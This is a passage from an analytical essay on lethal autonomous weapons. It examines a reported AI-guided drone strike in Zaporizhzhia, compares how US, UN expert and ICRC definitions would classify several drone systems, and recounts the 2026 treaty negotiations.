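
The missing antenna does not prove that the drone chose its own target, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates or controlled through a fibre-optic cable can do without one. The computer does not show what its software did, because Nvidia also sells the Jetson Orin for civilian robots. The code is the most important evidence. It suggests that the drone carried target profiles and could choose an object that matched one of them, with no channel for a person to approve the choice.

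UNIDIR doubted that this kind of inspection would always give a clear answer, but here it gave a fairly good one because the Russians had left the computer unprotected. CSIS reports that Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it. That encryption would also hinder anyone trying to establish whether a Ukrainian drone selects its own targets.

The attack was less autonomous than the phrase "killer AI drone" suggests. Ukrainian experts think an operator chose a petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there and pick out propane tanks by itself. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached its target. The three victims died because it missed, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it had selected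 them.

Outsiders also cannot confirm all of the findings, which come from officials and experts in Ukraine, a party to the war. Reporters saw the remains of two similar drones, and Nvidia identified its computer from their photographs, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, Dubow (2026) suggests that this may have been Russia's first use of a drone that relied entirely on onboard AI to choose its target and detonate. The drones that Stepanenko described a year earlier make that doubtful. The Insider reports a narrower claim by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, that this was the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians.

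### Field use by late 2026

Software that locks on after a person has chosen the target is now common. Meduza reports that this is still the only form of machine vision that Russia or Ukraine has used at scale in attacks. Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish an attack after losing contact, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report citing an analyst in a drone regiment.

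Weapons that select their own targets are now in repeated trials. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own, which seems to conflict with the official ban on autonomous targeting in the final stage. In November, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons, described drones and missiles that keep homing after losing their link as weapons that Russia already uses. It attributed reports of others that search for and choose their own targets to Ukrainian intelligence.

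These developments fit Kayser's forecast of continued steps fairly well. Writers have announced a historic first for Libya in 2020, Chasiv Yar in 2024 and Zaporizhzhia in 2026, but each time the evidence does not rule out an earlier case or a person who still made part of the decision. For the crew of a particular drone, though, the change can be abrupt, because a software update alone may remove the need for approval.

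The steps also may not all lead toward more autonomy. Armies in Ukraine turned to autonomy largely because they kept losing contact with their drones, so a link the enemy cannot jam gives them less reason to remove the operator.

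## Which of the ten systems would proposed treaty rules cover?

Kayser leaves open how people can judge whether a pattern of sensor data represents a lawful target when a weapon searches for hours over a wide area. Under existing law, whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines what this duty requires when software picks the target in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

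Soldiers who fire at a particular radar can check it first, but those who launch a weapon to look for radars of a certain type have no particular radar to check yet. Sari reads the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as still requiring the operator to complete the check before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty concerns the object the weapon actually attacks, and nobody knows which object that is until the weapon finds it. Operators then can't finish weighing expected civilian harm against military gain either, since they must verify the target first.

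Some patterns are safer to rely on than others. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Its legal status changes, but it looks the same to a camera. A tank or a military radar is a military objective "by nature", so its status is much less likely to change between launch and strike.

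### Three ways to draw the line

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive is US policy, not a treaty proposal, and it limits autonomous weapons without banning them. Paul Scharre concludes in notes on the directive for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

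The Group of Governmental Experts could not agree on a definition in 2021, but it adopted a description by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the main sentence, which describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "without intervention by a human being operating the system" and in a way "that results in loss of life".

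The experts also agreed to exclude from the description cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. In an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair interprets this to mean that soldiers have chosen a specific group of targets when they identify a particular enemy formation, but not when they name only a category and let the weapon decide which members of it to attack.

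The ICRC uses the experts' description and proposes rules for the weapons that fit it. In August it urged states to keep a draft ban on using weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). It also proposed a ban on developing or using weapons "designed or used in such a manner" that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers them, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". For the remaining lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), it proposed the wording "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". The experts' final report includes neither ban, although the ICRC says the one on unpredictable weapons had broad support.

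### Five of Kayser's systems under each rule

The table applies these rules to five of the ten systems. Its answers are inferences from the 2021 profiles, so they are only as reliable as the manufacturers' claims those profiles are based on.

| System | US directive | Experts' description | ICRC's proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagull | Not autonomous | Outside | Do not apply |
| Mini Harpy, operator approves | Autonomous if the same weapon can switch modes | Unclear: it can attack alone, but here a person picks the target and time | If they apply, only objects that are military by nature |
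| Mini Harpy, "fully autonomous" | Autonomous | Inside | Allowed against military radars if the effects are predictable |
| Blowfish, recognising people | Semi-autonomous if a person picks the targets | Inside if it can already attack without approval | Prohibited if inside |
| Kargu | Semi-autonomous as its maker describes it | Inside if it can already attack without approval | If inside, prohibited against people and allowed against tanks |
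| Agile Condor | Not a weapon | Outside alone; possibly part of an armed combination | Do not apply while a person decides on each strike |

The Seagull is easy to classify because an operator fires its gun. The Mini Harpy is harder because it has two modes. The chair read the words "is capable of" in the experts' text as applying to everything after them, and said that the purpose a system was designed for does not matter. A Mini Harpy that can attack on its own would therefore be covered even when its crew approves every strike. But a crew that approves a strike on a particular radar has chosen a specific target and a time, which seems to meet the exclusion. The chair said that states should read the capability wording and the exclusion together, but did not explain what happens when they conflict.

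On the chair's reading, the phrase about loss of life requires only that a weapon can kill. The rules would therefore still cover the Mini Harpy, even though it targets equipment, because a warhead that destroys a radar can also kill the crew beside it. The phrase was a late addition, absent from the draft of June 2026, as Sari quotes it, and from the corresponding passage in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

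The American and international tests can lead to different results for the Kargu and the Blowfish. Suppose the software in a Kargu could already find and attack a target alone, but its maker has locked that function and intends a person to approve every attack. American officials could reasonably call it semi-autonomous, because their definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do. The international experts considered wording based on purpose but did not adopt it, so their description might cover the Kargu because of the locked function. It is unclear how broadly "capable" should be read. If it included anything a future software update could add, almost any remotely operated weapon with a camera would qualify, perhaps even the Seagull. A narrower reading would count only functions already installed, but an outsider would have trouble checking what those are.

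This ambiguity matters more under the ICRC's proposal. Under the American test, it makes no difference whether the Blowfish recognises people or trucks. Under the ICRC's ban, a Blowfish that could attack without approval and carried a target profile for people would be illegal to develop, even if an army planned to use it only against vehicles. If it needed approval to attack, the ban would not apply, and an operator could use the same software to find people and then order the attack. The ICRC's rules therefore cover both a weapon's design and its use, though the restriction to military objectives by nature covers only use. Under that restriction, an army could own a Mini Harpy and send it after an air-defence radar, but not after an airport radar that the enemy was using for military purposes.

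In EJIL: Talk!, Sari explains why a system like the Agile Condor, which only nominates targets, might still be covered. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would leave out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example. The adopted words, "operating together", are looser. The chair thought the change made no real difference, but Sari doubts it. In a network, a sensor may find a target, a computer may confirm it and another machine may attack, and these roles can change during an operation. If someone connected an Agile Condor to a drone's missiles without a person in between, the pod could become part of an autonomous weapon. States might then have to give the pod the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Sari finds it unclear whether the experts intended this.

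The other five systems raise few new problems. The Robotic Combat Vehicle resembled the Seagull in 2021 because people operated its weapons, and the Drone 40 and the Marker resemble the Kargu. The exclusion applies to the KUB when an operator enters the coordinates of one parked vehicle and sets the time of attack, because a person has chosen the target. If the operator instead loads an image of a type of vehicle, and the KUB really can search for a match, the description covers it because the machine chooses a target within that category. Whether the description covers the JARI depends on how specific its commands are.

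### Do broad definitions catch too much?

A definition broad enough to cover the Mini Harpy also covers weapons that navies have used for decades without much controversy. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. According to Sari, it searches for threats, evaluates them, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. It is autonomous under the American test. It probably also fits the experts' description, since it can kill people by shooting down a crewed aircraft.

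The main proposals would not ban every weapon they define, so this objection is weaker against them than against a treaty that did. The campaign wants to prohibit only some autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the experts' draft for combining prohibitions with regulations. Under the ICRC's rules, a ship could keep its Phalanx because missiles and military aircraft are military objectives by nature and the gun does not target people. Sari notes that armies have mostly used such systems where there are few civilians. The experts' final report also lists measures for complying with the law, including suitable limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible.

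Limits of this kind would apply differently to the Phalanx and a two-hour Mini Harpy flight, even though both weapons select their own targets. The Phalanx defends the space around one ship with a crew on board. The Mini Harpy may search a large area that its operators last checked before launch, so an army would have to shorten the flight, choose an emptier area or keep someone watching the video. The limits would apply whether or not a weapon is new or uses artificial intelligence, but their effect depends on armies setting them honestly, and the word "suitable" leaves armies a lot of discretion.

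### Is existing law enough?

The United States has opposed a binding treaty for years. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that "it is not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument", and pointed to basic disagreements among states. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, summarised by 日本時事新聞, the American government argued that states can apply a non-binding document at once, without waiting for ratification, and can revise it more easily as technology and military practice change. It also argued that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown that these weapons need new legal limits.

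Russia, too, says that existing law is enough. The basic argument is that, whatever weapon an army uses, it may not attack civilians or cause them harm out of proportion to the military gain. If a drone cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, sending it into a village full of farmers is already illegal.

The ICRC accepts that existing law applies but thinks the law leaves too much to judgement in each case. It struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender, and the weapon would have to recognise them. The ICRC also worries about risks that the laws of war do not fully cover. Police could use weapons designed for battle, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals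 could also acquire these weapons.

A ban would settle whether a use is legal before anyone built the weapon, while existing rules leave each army to decide whether its own software is good enough. It would therefore add something even if, as defenders of existing law can argue, such a high risk already makes the use illegal. But it would also forbid attacks that are lawful today, such as one on soldiers in a trench with no civilians for miles around. Restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature would go further, since they could not attack an ordinary truck full of ammunition that a pilot could lawfully attack. The restriction would also have ruled out a mission like the apparent one against propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, however well the drone worked.

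The American demand for proof of a need is less persuasive than it sounds, because few such weapons have been in use and investigators have struggled to establish what happened in the reported cases. If states wait for clear evidence of harm, it may come only after many armies own the weapons. The claim that autonomy protects civilians also needs evidence. It is most plausible for attacks on recognisable military equipment, which the ICRC's rules would still allow.

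The Stop Killer Robots campaign puts more weight on responsibility. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without meaningful human control, and that such control requires users to understand how a weapon functions. The experts' report affirms that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine, but that principle doesn't determine how a court should treat an operator who followed the instructions and could not have foreseen the strike. Sari's question about when someone must verify a target is similar, because states that agree on the existing duty can still disagree about how to meet it. They could settle that in a non-binding document, as the United States prefers, though an army could ignore such a document more easily than a binding rule.

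The delegate of Turkey, where the Kargu is made, told the group of experts that references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also holds that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### The Seventh Review Conference

States had to decide in November 2026 what to do with the experts' text. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report understated the progress but was good enough to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' work. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half of its 128 parties, but its parties decide by consensus.

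The proposals differed in speed as well as legal force. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Another proposal set a deadline of 2028, with 15 days of meetings a year. The United States suggested ten days a year and a first draft of a non-binding document by the end of 2029.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the stronger wording was removed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the proposal for a protocol by 2028 were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, delegates were looking at a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half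 past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of this happened behind closed doors. According to 日本時事新聞, the conference's final document does not name the states that objected. But Løvold's account of Russia's role fits the country's earlier resistance, and the outcome is not in dispute.

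The experts now have two years to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a small advance on their previous mandate, which was only to formulate "elements of an instrument". They will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the convention's parties will hear about their progress at a meeting from 10 to 12 November. In 2028 the experts must report and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but allowed that people could see the glass as half empty. UN secretary-general António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin that year.

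A majority can do more in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution urging the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution left the kind of instrument open, so a vote for it was not necessarily a vote for a binding treaty. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

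Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could then write stronger rules, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Japan, which in 2024 preferred "effective rules" to binding ones, argued for keeping the countries with advanced technology involved. In a joint paper on moving to negotiations, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) listed 44 backers, including France and Germany. None of the six countries that produced Kayser's ten systems was on the list.
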